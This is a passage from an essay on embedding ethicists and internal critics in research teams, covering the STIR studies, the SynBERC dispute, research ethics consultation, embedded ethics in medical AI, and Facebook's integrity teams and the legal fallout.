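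The waste case is more persuasive because the researcher had dismissed the public's possible concerns and stood to gain nothing from changing his practice. Soon after the discussion, he stopped putting the material in ordinary bins and called a meeting about whether it was hazardous. The group couldn't settle the question. The researcher and Miorin concluded that the rules were unclear, which a regulator could learn only from someone who knew what happened in the lab.

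Fisher and Guston attribute changes in practice to six of the ten doctoral students, though they don't describe them all. They were reporting to their funder and naturally chose encouraging examples. But they also report that a year and a half after Schuurbiers left his second laboratory, its director said only some of the changes had lasted. He suggested that these were the ones connected with a student's own reasons for doing the research.

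The method is still in use, but the evidence for it hasn't become much stronger. Yaddanapudi and colleagues (2026) followed four young researchers on a German COVID-19 project; a fifth had dropped out for lack of time. One of the four at first saw public events as a drain on laboratory time, but twelve weeks later was keen to join the institute's open day. In the meantime, members of the public had responded warmly to this person's research, which would encourage most people even without the four-box exercise. Another participant moved project money around within the research group, which is firmer evidence of a change in behaviour. The study had no comparison group, and after weekly discussions about society with an interviewer, participants know what sort of answer the interviewer hopes to hear at the end.

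### The breakdown at SynBERC

SynBERC began in 2006 with the aim of turning biology into an engineering discipline, in which researchers could assemble organisms from standard parts. Rabinow and Bennett (2009) recall that NSF officials told Jay Keasling, the chemist who was to direct the centre, that he would get the award only if he included an "ethics" component. They add that Keasling and his colleagues were perfectly willing. The NSF wanted something better than ELSI, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, a review of Rabinow and Bennett's book about the experience.

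The result was a research programme called Human Practices, on an equal footing with the centre's three biology programmes. In *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, Rabinow and Bennett argue that ethicists, anthropologists and biologists share a set of problems, and that working on them together requires more than observing, advising or submitting to oversight. Their aim was far more ambitious than STIR's. A STIR visitor helped one scientist think through one decision at a time, whereas Rabinow and Bennett expected to help define the problems.

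It was less clear what they would deliver. An undated overview, SynBERC's *Human Practice*, assigns the applied questions of security, health and environmental risk, and intellectual property to Kenneth Oye of MIT, and "Ethics and Ontology" to Rabinow. But Rabinow also directed Human Practices, and security became the main subject of the quarrel. In *Human Practices*, a set of slides, Rabinow named "flourishing" as the group's metric, which would have been little help to a biologist who needed to decide quickly which DNA orders to worry about.

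The fullest public account of the dispute is Jennifer Gollan's New York Times article *Lab Fight Raises U.S. Security Issues* (2011). Gollan writes that Rabinow's job was to evaluate the security and ethical implications of the research and report to the centre's leaders. He could recommend changes, but nothing in her account suggests that he could require them.

Rabinow said he had proposed practical ways to improve security and prepare for disasters, in memorandums, published papers and private conversations with Keasling, and that SynBERC had largely ignored them. One of his main worries was that somebody could order harmless-looking stretches of DNA from commercial suppliers and assemble them into a deadly virus. He said the suppliers could not tell what the pieces would make once joined. He thought the scientists were indifferent to their responsibility to the society that paid them.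 Anthony Stavrianakis, a STIR researcher and one of Rabinow's doctoral students at SynBERC, said it was simply untrue that everything was under control.

Keasling said that Rabinow had failed to do his job, both in communicating what he wanted to do and in carrying it out. He called the idea of a terrorist ordering customised genetic sequences "kind of far-fetched", and SynBERC maintained that biologists had used the same kinds of DNA and proteins since the 1970s. Kevin Costa, the administrative director, was more conciliatory. He said that the centre had wanted to put security proposals into practice but that nobody had taken the lead, because the biologists were waiting for Rabinow and he was waiting for them to show more enthusiasm. Costa also complained that Rabinow never produced a handbook that scientists and companies could understand, or the advice that industrial partners wanted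 on talking to the public after an accident. Rabinow replied that his work wasn't hard to understand and that public communication wasn't his responsibility.

The NSF had largely taken the centre's side. In March 2010 it reported that parts of the centre's security research seemed to be mainly observation, whereas it wanted "proactive and developmental" work. It also said that progress would require a change in leadership. Six months later the centre replaced Rabinow with Drew Endy. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011. Three of his doctoral students also left. The NSF's spokeswoman declined to tell Gollan the reasons for the recommendation.

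The funder's criticism fits Costa's account of a scholar who wouldn't write the handbook. It fits Rabinow's account nearly as well, since an adviser whose recommendations aren't acted on will have only observations to show. The memorandums to Keasling would help decide between the two if they contain proposals specific enough for a laboratory to follow, but Gollan doesn't quote them. The US government shared Rabinow's concern about the danger, and in October 2010 it asked DNA suppliers to screen orders voluntarily for dangerous sequences. That makes his warning look reasonable, but it doesn't show that he was good at getting colleagues to act on it.

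Endy was a bioengineer at Stanford and SynBERC's strategic director. He could speak to the biologists as one of them and was much better placed than Rabinow to get a security rule adopted. But he also had a large stake in the success of the field he was supposed to question. If this was capture, it happened through a change of personnel. Rabinow hadn't come round to the biologists' view, so the centre gave the job to someone who started closer to it.

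The work continued after the quarrel. EBRC (2019), SynBERC's successor, describes an integrated policy group at the centre that dealt with biosafety and biosecurity, environmental regulation, ownership and the training of leaders. These topics are closer to Oye's original assignment than to Rabinow's.

### The price of a welcome

Laboratories may have continued to welcome STIR because it never challenged their purpose. Stavrianakis, who saw both programmes from the inside, comes close to saying so. But he was Rabinow's student and co-author, and his idea of a worthwhile collaboration came from that work, so he was unlikely to be satisfied with a result like better waste disposal.

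Stavrianakis's evidence comes from a laboratory in Basel, where a researcher named Giovanni was developing a way to produce an antibiotic against drug-resistant bacteria. He and Giovanni filled in the sheet's four boxes together. The opportunity was how to bring the drug to market, and the main consideration was that few pharmaceutical companies were investing in antibiotics. As one alternative, Giovanni proposed approaching cosmetics companies, since the drug also worked against acne. Although the project had begun as a response to a global health problem, the switch to skin care caused no visible discomfort. Stavrianakis typed up the sheet and gave Giovanni a copy, hoping to provoke further thought. About a week later, Giovanni said that a large local drug company had hired him.

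Giovanni already understood his situation well, and the exercise helped him describe it. Stavrianakis argues that the method generally worked this way. It took the scientists' purposes as given and reflected their reasoning back to them, which left the social scientist no place to bring in problems of his own. Working inside the laboratory confined STIR as much as working outside it had confined ELSI. Ruth could use Fisher's boxes to get the engineers to think about their training data, but the boxes would be much less use to her if she had come to believe that landlords shouldn't score tenants by computer at all.

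Schuurbiers concedes much of this. He writes that the embedded scholar, as a guest, depends on the hosts' approval, and that critical views "cannot be allowed to disrupt good relationships". In a serious disagreement about values, the ethicist has no authority to rely on.

Fisher defends the approach by arguing that the alternatives hadn't worked. Before the STIR researchers left for their laboratories, he told them that scientists are highly autonomous and that attempts to direct them from outside were not necessarily misguided, just ineffective. He also wanted to disprove the belief that social scientists slow research down. Schuurbiers adds that his students became willing to examine their values only after they had found him useful in planning experiments. On this view, helping with a gel or a calculation earns the trust needed to raise harder questions.

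If that is right, visitors who stay longer should eventually get harder questions answered. Twelve weeks is a short time to test this. Fisher's 33 months in Colorado are a better test, but the change he liked to cite from them, the new material, helped the laboratory as well as the environment. None of the changes he and Guston describe made a laboratory give up a goal. The waste case does show that a visitor could occasionally get a scientist to take some trouble for other people's benefit. Fisher wasn't sure this was enough. Stavrianakis quotes him wondering whether the tragedy of STIR might be that "we're simply doing the modern project better".

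Comparing SynBERC with STIR cannot prove that visitors who challenge a laboratory's goals become unwelcome, because the two programmes differed in too many other ways. STIR's laboratories had agreed to take a visitor, whereas SynBERC's biologists had to accept an ethics group to get their grant. STIR visitors left after three months, before anyone could tire of them, and they owed the laboratory nothing. Rabinow received about $723,000 over five years, and his hosts understandably expected a product. It is quite possible that a gentler anthropologist with the same vague assignment would have lost the post too, or that Rabinow would have kept it if he had written the handbook.

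STIR offers little evidence on capture because its visitors arrived with no position to give up, but they became attached to their hosts. Conley learned to run genetic tests well enough to impress the geneticists, who later invited her to write with them, and Fisher published a letter in *Nature* with three of the laboratory directors. Conley's skill helped her gain trust and ask better questions, but it would also have made a harsh report on the laboratory more awkward to write.

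In *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa* (2011), the sociologist Brian Wynne praises Schuurbiers's work but doubts that reflective scientists can redirect a technology while their funders, customers and regulators carry on as before. He wants the same exercises tried with funding councils and industrial sponsors too, though he expects some of them to refuse.

Wynne's example of research goals that did change involves no embedded skeptic. From about 1996, British protesters campaigned against genetically modified crops, and some of them destroyed field trials. In 2004 a panel convened by the country's main public funder of plant science called for taking public concerns into account and giving more priority to crops without transplanted genes. Three years later the funder began to shift its money accordingly. Wynne gives part of the credit to scientists who listened and to social scientists,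 himself included, who had studied what the public objected to. But the protesters did not depend on an invitation that laboratories could withdraw, and the new funding priorities affected which experiments laboratories could afford to run.

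## Ethicists in medical research and medical AI

At many American universities and hospitals, a scientist who is unsure whether a study treats its patients fairly can ask an ethicist for advice. This service, called research ethics consultation, is about the mildest way to bring a skeptic into research. The consultant usually stays outside the team and can't stop a study. That power belongs to the institutional review board, which must approve research on people. At ITHS, a medical research institute in Seattle, the consultants' recommendations are advisory, and their conversations with scientists are generally confidential.

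Dorfman and Wilfond (2012), in *Research Ethics Consultation Services*, date the first formal consultation service to 1997, at the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Interest grew sharply after 2006, when the NIH began a programme of grants for clinical research and required applicants to have a procedure for handling ethical concerns. By 2010, 33 of the 46 institutions with such a grant had a service, but few scientists used them. According to Scientific American's *Does Your Average Scientist Need an Ethicist on Call?*, fewer than half of the services had taken a call from a researcher in the previous year, and only six had taken more than ten.

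Demand had risen somewhat by 2021, when Taylor, Porter and colleagues surveyed 43 services in the United States and Canada for *Current landscape of research ethics consultation services* (2022). Only four had gone a year without a request, though almost two-thirds had handled fewer than ten. Close to two-thirds of the services were at least six years old, even though the NIH had stopped requiring applicants to pay for ethics work.

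Porter, Danis and colleagues (2018), in *The Emergence of Clinical Research Ethics Consultation*, analysed 359 consultation requests that ten institutions handled in 2012 and 2013. Nearly half concerned informed consent, and 16% concerned the balance of risks and benefits. In one case that consultants later discussed, researchers had enrolled newborns with their parents' consent. Years later they wanted to make contact again but didn't know whether to approach the parents or the grown child. Of all the requests, 54% came while researchers were collecting data, after a review board had approved the study. The consultants were evidently dealing with questions that approval had left open, but by then it was late to change a study's design. Early requests were more common at Johns Hopkins, where 35% of the 76 requests received between 2005 and 2007 concerned studies still in development, according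 to Relias Media's *Ethics consultation services answer faculty questions*.

Hardly anyone has checked whether scientists follow the advice. Only two of the services that Taylor and colleagues surveyed tracked outcomes, by counting the grants and review-board approvals that followed a consultation. The researchers asked how the services would evaluate themselves with unlimited money. Most (63%) would ask the scientists whether they were satisfied, and four would check whether anyone had followed the recommendations. Two suggested a randomized trial of whether a consultation makes approval more likely. Such a trial would mainly measure how well ethicists help scientists get through review, which may have little to do with how patients fare. It would also need many services, since one with ten requests a year would take decades to supply enough projects.

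### Scientists who don't call

An ethics consultant can help only with problems that a scientist notices and is willing to mention. *Biomedical Scientists' Perceptions of Ethical and Social Implications* (McCormick, Boyce and Cho, 2009) reports a survey of 856 researchers at seven American universities, of whom 8% had ever discussed such implications with a bioethicist. About half (51%) thought a consultation service would be at least moderately useful to researchers at their institution, but only 36% thought it would be useful to them personally. Junior scientists had an additional reason to avoid a consultation. "I could get into trouble with my boss," one postdoctoral researcher said.

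Others may not recognise an ethical problem when they have one. For *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*, Fantus, Li and colleagues (2026) held two focus groups with 13 people from five American academic institutions. One participant had studied ethics at medical school but never thought about it in machine-learning research until a journal's reviewers brought it up. The same person had received so little training in AI ethics that they said, "I don't even know what the problems are." Another said they concentrated on accuracy, "something that will make the model better", rather than on ethics. Neither would have had much reason to ring a consultant. If Ruth had been on call instead of on the team, the engineers would probably have treated the choice between rent payments and landlords' decisions as a technical matter and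 not consulted her.

Participants in the focus groups wanted clearer guidelines, checklists, more varied data from other institutions, and somebody on the review board who understands AI. Some wanted a bioethicist on the research team. This is encouraging for supporters of embedding, but the sample was tiny, and more than half of the participants were graduate students or research assistants. The moderator had also introduced herself as having a background in bioethics, which would have made it awkward to say that bioethicists weren't useful. And one participant first took ethics seriously because of reviewers who could keep a paper out of a good journal, and a consultant has no comparable power.

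Compulsory consultation would reach the scientists who don't call. Porter and colleagues oppose it as a general rule because it would slow review and take up the time of already scarce consultants. It also wouldn't make the consultants more independent. Dorfman and Wilfond write that a consultant who finds further problems in a study may need to answer only the question the scientist asked. *Who Are You Going to Call?* (2025), an interview study of consultants, reports that support for a service often depended on whether the institution's leaders helped make it part of the university's research.

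### The Munich method

Since 2019, a group at the Technical University of Munich has put ethicists and social scientists on teams that develop medical AI. Fiske (2024) counts seven such projects in *Experiences from embedding ethics in health AI*. In *Embedded ethics*, McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022) propose that an ethicist meet with developers regularly from the start, ideally as a dedicated member of the team. The group argues that developers shouldn't wait until they see a problem to consult an ethicist, since they may miss it or prefer to ignore it.

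McLennan and colleagues take as their model Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who has worked for years inside Harvard's Wyss Institute for Biologically Inspired Engineering. She attends laboratory meetings, writes papers with the scientists and helps them draft research protocols. She is more fully a member of the team than the ethicists in the other medical cases. Someone who helps write a protocol can raise an objection before a review board sees the study, but may find it harder to criticise the experiment afterwards. McLennan and colleagues call the arrangement a success but do not describe any experiment that it changed.

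Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues (2024) explain in *Embedded Ethics in Practice* how the Munich group works. An ethicist who joins a project reads up on the technology and its ethics, identifies who has an interest in the result, and agrees with the team on what the job includes. The agreement is important because engineers often hope the ethicist will act as an ethics board and judge whether their research is acceptable. The ethicist then attends the team's regular meetings and, where possible, works in the same place.

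The group's toolbox has nine methods. The ethicist starts with literature reviews and stakeholder analyses, then observes the team at work and interviews its members to learn how they make decisions. The ethicist also uses focus groups and outside interviews to find out what patients, nurses and others think, and bias analyses to look for groups missing from the data and factors the developers forgot to include. The ethicist shares the findings with the team through workshops and jointly written papers.

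A Munich ethicist eventually has to recommend what the team should do and defend that recommendation, whereas a STIR visitor was meant to avoid making suggestions. McLennan and colleagues ask ethicists to name the ethical theory behind each recommendation and explain why it suits the project. They also want every team to agree at the start who makes the final decisions and what happens when an ethicist and a developer disagree. One model they offer, from hospital ethics, gives the lead developer the final decision, so the ethicist can argue but has no veto.

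### From a workshop to a model card

The Munich group's DR-AI project developed diagnostic software for dermatology and radiology. The concern was that medical AI depends heavily on its setting, but developers often don't tell others what a model is for and where it stops being reliable. A program that classifies skin lesions well at one clinic may do worse on patients whose skin looks different from the skin in most of its training images. A computer scientist who later downloads the model can't know this unless someone has written it down.

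The ethicists took part in the project's strategic discussions and did their own research at the clinic. They also held workshops based on model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose and performance. In the workshops, ethicists and developers discussed the model's intended uses, unsuitable uses, factors that could distort its results, and ethical considerations. These discussions shaped the limitations section of a paper about classifying skin lesions, and the team added a model card as an appendix. Theresa Willem, the lead author of the toolbox paper, co-wrote the skin lesion paper with three others.

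Willem and colleagues don't report any change to the classifier itself. The workshops gave other researchers better information about the model. That is worthwhile, particularly if it keeps someone from using the software on the wrong patients, but nobody has reported whether it has done so.

The METHAD project came closer to changing a design. Two software engineers, a doctor and an ethicist built a program to advise on moral dilemmas in medicine, such as whether to go ahead with a treatment. A program that considered only how long patients would live might recommend an operation that gave someone six more months, all of them in intensive care. The team looked for other factors it might have missed and added the relevant ones, including expected quality of life after treatment. But the ethicist had helped to choose the program's moral framework, so there was no earlier version to compare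 it with. As one of the program's builders, the ethicist would also have found it awkward to argue that hospitals shouldn't take moral advice from a computer.

Other projects produced findings whose effects are harder to trace. In a study of brain implants, the ethicists noticed gaps in the plans for patients after a trial ended, such as who would maintain the device. They concluded that trials needed exit plans and identified who should help write them, but don't say whether anyone did. In a project on chest X-rays, researchers found that the gap in the software's performance between men and women was wider among old patients than young ones, which left old women at a particular disadvantage. Checking by sex or age alone could have understated this problem.

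In a project on care robots, nursing students suggested uses for the robots that the engineers hadn't thought of. Engineers and nurses later built a Lego model robot together and agreed on a framework for responsible research. Willem and colleagues report that it helped to reorient later work, though they don't say which part of the robot or the research changed.

### Too close to ask

The European project 4D PICTURE is developing tools to help people with breast cancer, prostate cancer or melanoma choose a treatment. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* (Bak, Hartman and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 ethical challenges that the project's ethicists found by reviewing it while they worked on it, ranging from biased data to whether researchers feel safe admitting a mistake.

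One of their examples shows what an ethicist can contribute to a technical decision. A model that predicts quality of life after a stroke may be more accurate if it includes the patient's postcode, because people in poorer neighbourhoods fare worse on average. Including the postcode may be justified if a health service uses the predictions to send more help to those neighbourhoods, but if it uses them to decide whose treatment is worth the money, people will lose treatment because of where they live. Developers therefore need to know what the model is for, as well as which version is more accurate, before they decide whether to include the postcode. Ruth's engineers would need to know the same about their model if they considered adding the neighbourhood to a tenant's score.

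The changes Bak and colleagues report are modest. The ethicists got environmental sustainability, which wasn't in the original plan, onto the project's agenda and asked every work group to explain at the next general meeting how it would address the issue. They also began working with the project's design researchers on the ethical problems of following patients around a hospital.

Bak and colleagues warn that because an embedded ethicist works so close to the research, there is a risk that "more fundamental ethical questions will not be discussed". Their example is the growing influence of large technology companies on health care. An ethicist can spend months improving the privacy protections of a hospital's software without anyone asking whether the hospital should depend on the company that supplies it. The development team could do little about the answer, and the ethicist's assignment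 covers only the project. Bak and colleagues also admit that their focus on one European project limited their discussion of biased data, and that poorer countries may lack the data altogether.

Their way of compiling the list probably made this harder to avoid. They discussed and refined the categories with the project's researchers, then presented the results at a general meeting in 2023 to check for omissions. The researchers could correct mistakes about their own work, but they were unlikely to point out that the project itself was the problem. For future reviews, Bak and colleagues suggest adding a check by an outside ethicist. Two of them, Marieke Bak and Alena Buyx, also helped write the Munich toolbox paper, so the warning comes from people who believe in the method and had little to gain by publicising its weaknesses.

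### Successes in the ethicists' own words

Nearly all the reports of success come from the ethicists or their close colleagues, who also want funders to pay for more posts like theirs. Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time position for the whole length of a project and call on funders to pay for it. They may well be right that a part-time visitor would miss too much. Funders would still want to know what such a position achieves, but neither Willem and colleagues nor Bak and colleagues compare their projects with similar ones that had no ethicist. The surveys of consultation services have no such comparison group either.

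None of these accounts mentions a team that stopped a project or gave up its main goal because of an ethicist. That isn't necessarily a failure, since most of the Munich projects aimed to diagnose or treat disease and perhaps none of them deserved to be cancelled. But Willem and colleagues also don't describe any dispute that an ethicist lost, though there must have been a few in seven projects over several years. Accounts of those disputes would show more about the ethicists' power than an account of another successful workshop.

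There is even less evidence on capture. Nobody recorded the ethicists' opinions of a technology before they joined and again when they left. Willem and colleagues note a related difficulty when ethicists interview their teammates. Teammates may leave things unsaid because they are uncomfortable telling a colleague, and the ethicist can't press too hard because they have to respect the working relationship.

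### Guarding against ethics washing

McLennan and colleagues take the danger of ethics washing seriously. They expect companies to disregard ethical advice when it conflicts with profit, and think some form of enforcement will sometimes be necessary, through regulation, certification or voluntary measures. They mention the ethics seals and compliance programmes of other industries as models. They also want ethicists to keep their work separate from any effort to make a product more acceptable or easier to sell.

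If a company could earn a seal merely by employing an ethicist, the seal would make ethics washing easier. The most useful of the proposed safeguards is therefore probably a public report on each project. McLennan and colleagues suggest that it list the main ethical issues, the reasoning behind each decision, relevant disagreements and anything left unresolved. Readers could then see when a company had kept a feature despite the ethicist's objection. But the report would have to respect confidentiality and intellectual property, which would give the company grounds for removing the most interesting parts.

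McLennan and colleagues leave open who would pay. They imagine public money funding the first academic projects, and think companies might take over once embedded ethics has proved its value to development and to "the bottom line". Companies have a financial reason to avoid scandals, so company funding could work for many problems. But an ethicist who has to justify the post in those terms will find it hardest to defend advice that makes a product safer for patients but less profitable.

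## Integrity teams at Facebook

From 2017 Facebook employed "integrity teams" to work on misinformation, hate speech and other harms on its platform. They often recommended changes that might make people use the product less, which is the hardest kind of advice to defend inside a company. Records of what happened to that advice are unusually good because in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, including dated objections and the results of product tests. In these tests, Facebook changed the feed for a sample of users and compared them with users whose feed did not change. The tests could measure the effects of a change, but not whether Facebook would have made it without the skeptic who proposed it.

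### How the feed ranked posts

Facebook's machine-learning models predict how a user will respond to each available post, and a formula turns the predictions into a score. The highest-scoring posts appear at the top of the feed. In January 2018 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), especially between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that the internal points system gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a substantial comment 30. The system then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

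Suppose the models predict that out of 100 people who see a wedding photo, 20 will like it and one will write a long comment. Out of 100 who see a furious post about immigration, they predict five likes, four angry reactions and three long comments. If a like is worth 1 point, an angry reaction 5 and a long comment 30, the photo scores 20 + 30 = 50 and the post scores 5 + 20 + 90 = 115. The post therefore ranks higher, even though the commenters may only be insulting one another. The real formula was far more complicated but had the same weakness.

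Zuckerberg said that interacting with people was better for users than passively watching videos, and he correctly predicted that users would spend less time on Facebook. Internal memos also show a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users.

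Company researchers soon found that publishers and political parties were adapting to the formula. One Polish party's social media managers estimated that it had led them to increase the share of their posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Politicians have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own negative posts, but Facebook's data scientists also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

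### Who had to agree

Integrity staff worked in teams spread around the company, close to the engineers who ran the products. They could design and test changes but couldn't launch a significant one on their own. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reports that they needed approval from engineering managers and the policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments. Employees called this process "Eat Your Veggies". When the departments disagreed, Zuckerberg made the decision.

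Facebook's policy department, under Joel Kaplan, handled relations with governments and also had a say in content rules. A data scientist who was leaving the company in December 2020 objected to this in an internal memo, *Political Influences on Content Policy*. He wrote that policy and communications staff often blocked changes that could harm powerful politicians. In June of that year, the engineering lead of Civic Integrity, the group that worked on elections and politics, had proposed separating government relations from content policy. One colleague pointed out in the comments that Twitter already kept them separate.

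Lindsey Shepard, a former marketing director who helped set up the approval process, defended it to Horwitz and Seetharaman as a response to a reasonable concern that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the platform. On her account, the policy staff were skeptics too, and the integrity engineers needed questioning. The policy staff had much more power than most embedded skeptics, since a bad review from them could end a project.

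### Predicted reshares

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Colleagues later concentrated on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI". The departing data scientist's papers give a simplified version:

V = γ₁ × upstream + γ₂ × downstream

V is the value of showing someone a post. "Upstream" is that person's predicted response, and "downstream" is the predicted response of other people if the person passes the post on. The two γs are weights. If both weights are 1, a health rumour with an upstream value of 40 and a downstream value of 80 scores 120 and ranks above a neighbour's post that scores 70. If γ₂ is zero for health posts, the rumour scores only 40 and ranks below the neighbour's post.

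In early tests, reducing the downstream part for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Hagey and Horwitz don't report the size of the reduction or the effect on user activity. In April, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other kinds of posts. She wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

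Facebook did test a wider version abroad. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal note, describes a month-long trial on 4% of users in most of the countries where the company feared violence, excluding the United States. One group got a feed with the downstream part removed for all posts. Staff planned to measure inflammatory content, misinformation, MSI and "sessions", the number of times people opened Facebook.

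The departing data scientist doubted that this was the right kind of fix, although he agreed with the integrity teams about political interference. If Facebook wanted as much engagement as possible for a given amount of bad content, he argued, it should demote the posts most likely to be bad. A penalty on everything likely to spread would also hit harmless posts. He added that the company still judged product teams on total engagement, so an engineer could win approval for a new signal that undid the penalty.

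His argument holds only if software can recognise bad posts. The staff who designed the foreign trial wanted a general penalty partly because their software missed many political posts in those countries. Both sides could be right, since a method that is inefficient in English may be the best one available in Ethiopia. The exchange is also a reason not to assume that every rejected integrity proposal was a good idea that executives suppressed.

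In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. By then it had seen user surveys and faced criticism over the riot at the US Capitol that January, so Stepanov's team deserves only part of the credit.

### The angry face

Even changing a single number could take years. From 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as much as five likes. An employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses the leaked documents to trace what happened next.

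In 2018, Facebook reduced the weight of each reaction to four likes. The following year, its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. That July, staff proposed cutting the weight of the angry face and several other reactions to one like or zero. Someone the article doesn't name stopped the plan's worldwide expansion at the last minute. "The voice of caution won out," an employee later wrote, explaining that the company had chosen not to treat some emotions differently from others. There was a reasonable case for caution, because protests against corrupt governments also make people angry. But integrity staff had to prove that a lower weight was safe, even though nobody had been required to justify the original weight of five likes.

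The plan succeeded after research found that users disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. In 2020 Facebook cut the value of every reaction to one and a half likes, and in September it cut the angry face to zero. Data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for the reductions. It isn't surprising that activity held steady, since users clicked the angry face 429 million times a week and the like button 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have added only about 3% to the points from likes.

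The delay therefore harmed users and gained the company very little. The argument that succeeded was about product quality, as in Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews.

### Bad for the world

In November 2020, integrity staff saw more clearly what Facebook would give up. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a project called "P(Bad for the World)". Facebook had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and they were more likely to answer "bad" for the posts that reached the most people. The team trained a model to predict which posts users would consider bad for the world and moved those posts down the feed.

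A strong version of the change made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. In its summary, the team called the results good except for the decrease in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". The new version demoted more posts, but less strongly, and left more of the objectionable material in the feed than the strong version had. It had no effect on sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

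According to the summary, the team itself changed course because of the lost sessions. One could call this capture, since people hired to reduce harm had adopted the growth staff's standard for an acceptable change. They may also have decided that a weak version was better than a strong one that would never launch. Roose and colleagues don't say how far sessions fell, so it is hard to judge the trade-off. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told them that the company never made a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent.

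Other proposals ran into objections about politics or fairness. Time reports one that Facebook's own staff dropped after hearing from Zuckerberg.

| Proposal | What happened | Reason given | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the reach of posts favoured by hyperactive users | Zuckerberg approved it but cut its weight by 80% | Kaplan worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers | Horwitz and Seetharaman |
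| Tell users when they had interacted with false news | Policy executives vetoed it, two people said | Fear that most notices would concern right-wing sites; an executive said the tool worked less well than hoped | Roose and colleagues |
| Demote pages that manufactured viral posts | Staff gave it lower priority after Zuckerberg's feedback | Other work had a "clearer integrity impact" | Time |
| Change which groups Facebook recommended | Vetoed in July 2020 | Possible accusations of bias during the US election | The departing data scientist |

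### The end of Civic Integrity

In December 2020, a month after the election, Facebook broke up Civic Integrity. Alex Heath of The Information reported that its roughly 300 people would join a larger organisation, Central Integrity, under the vice president Guy Rosen. Facebook said it was integrating the team's work more widely. That is a reasonable explanation, since methods developed for elections can also help against false health claims. But the election specialists lost their separate group and its leader, Samidh Chakrabarti, whom the company expected to look for a new role after taking leave. Six months earlier, the group's engineering lead had asked for a barrier between content rules and lobbying, though nobody has shown that the request was connected to the break-up.

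Some critics had left much earlier. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the feed's integrity team and championed the limit on hyperactive users, stayed for about a year. He told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he left because he was frustrated with executives' narrow focus on American politics. Not everyone left in protest. NDTV reported that Rob Leathern, who ran advertising integrity, left at the end of December 2020 after almost four years to work on consumer privacy. Chris Cox, the integrity teams' most senior supporter, left after a disagreement over private messaging but came back. In November 2020 he told employees he was proud of how Facebook had labelled election misinformation.

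By 2022 only about 60 people at Facebook, by then renamed Meta, worked primarily on elections, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*. The company also closed its Responsible Innovation team that year. PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies?'* reports that the team had just over 20 people, including ethicists, and had advised Facebook Dating not to offer a filter for race. Microsoft and OpenAI have also dissolved teams with comparable jobs.

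Haugen had worked on Civic Integrity. She gave documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and the Wall Street Journal, and a group of 17 American news organisations later examined the versions sent to Congress, according to CNN (2021). Zuckerberg suggested in a statement that critics were selecting documents to create a misleading picture of the company.

### From leaked research to court

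The disclosures had their largest legal consequences in cases about teenagers. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm some teenagers' mental health and body image. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) traces an investigation by state attorneys general to this and later newspaper reports. Twenty-nine states sued together in 2023, and a trial on behalf of four of them began in Oakland in August 2026.

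Lawyers had meanwhile obtained many more internal documents. School districts suing Meta described a 2020 study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports the districts' claim that Meta then shut the research down. Meta says the study's method was flawed, according to KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*. Such studies do have a real weakness, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so and may expect to feel better, but Meta could have designed a better study if it wanted to know the answer.

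Courts have disagreed about whether Meta's lawyers improperly interfered with research. Judge Yvonne Williams, in Washington, D.C., found that they had told researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their work to reduce the company's liability. She ordered Meta to hand over four documents from 2022 and 2023, ruling that attorney-client privilege didn't protect advice that furthered a possible fraud. Meta called the discussions routine and appropriate (Engadget, *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). In January 2026, a federal judge in California reached the opposite conclusion about certain Meta documents (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In July, the D.C. Court of Appeals let Williams's order stand, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

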